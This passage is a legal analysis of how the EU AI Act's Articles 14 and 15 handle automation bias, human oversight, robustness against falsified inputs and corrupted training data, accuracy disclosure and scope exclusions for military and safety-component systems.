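Making people aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since classroom training did not help professionals find planted false data. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects how a system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause the bias. Article 14 also has no matching duty to make people aware of disuse, although an adversary may want them to abandon a sound aid.

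When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The same falsified photograph can mislead both people, so the second confirmation is most useful if it draws on other evidence.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. The article also requires resilience to faults and mentions backup plans as one possible means. It is less clear how these duties apply when a program correctly reads a falsified scan, since the program itself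 has made no error.

Article 15 requires providers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. That figure could mislead an operator during an attack if it describes only the intact system. The instructions would be more useful if they also stated how accurate the aid is when particular sources are missing or false.

Some decision aids will fall outside these duties. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as the fusion aids in the Buffalo study. The amending law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the grounds for classing an AI system as high-risk. That law's preamble excludes systems that the provider intends solely for functions such as user assistance or convenience. An aid whose stated purpose is to prevent injury would still count as a safety component, so two similar products could be subject to different duties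 because their makers describe them differently.
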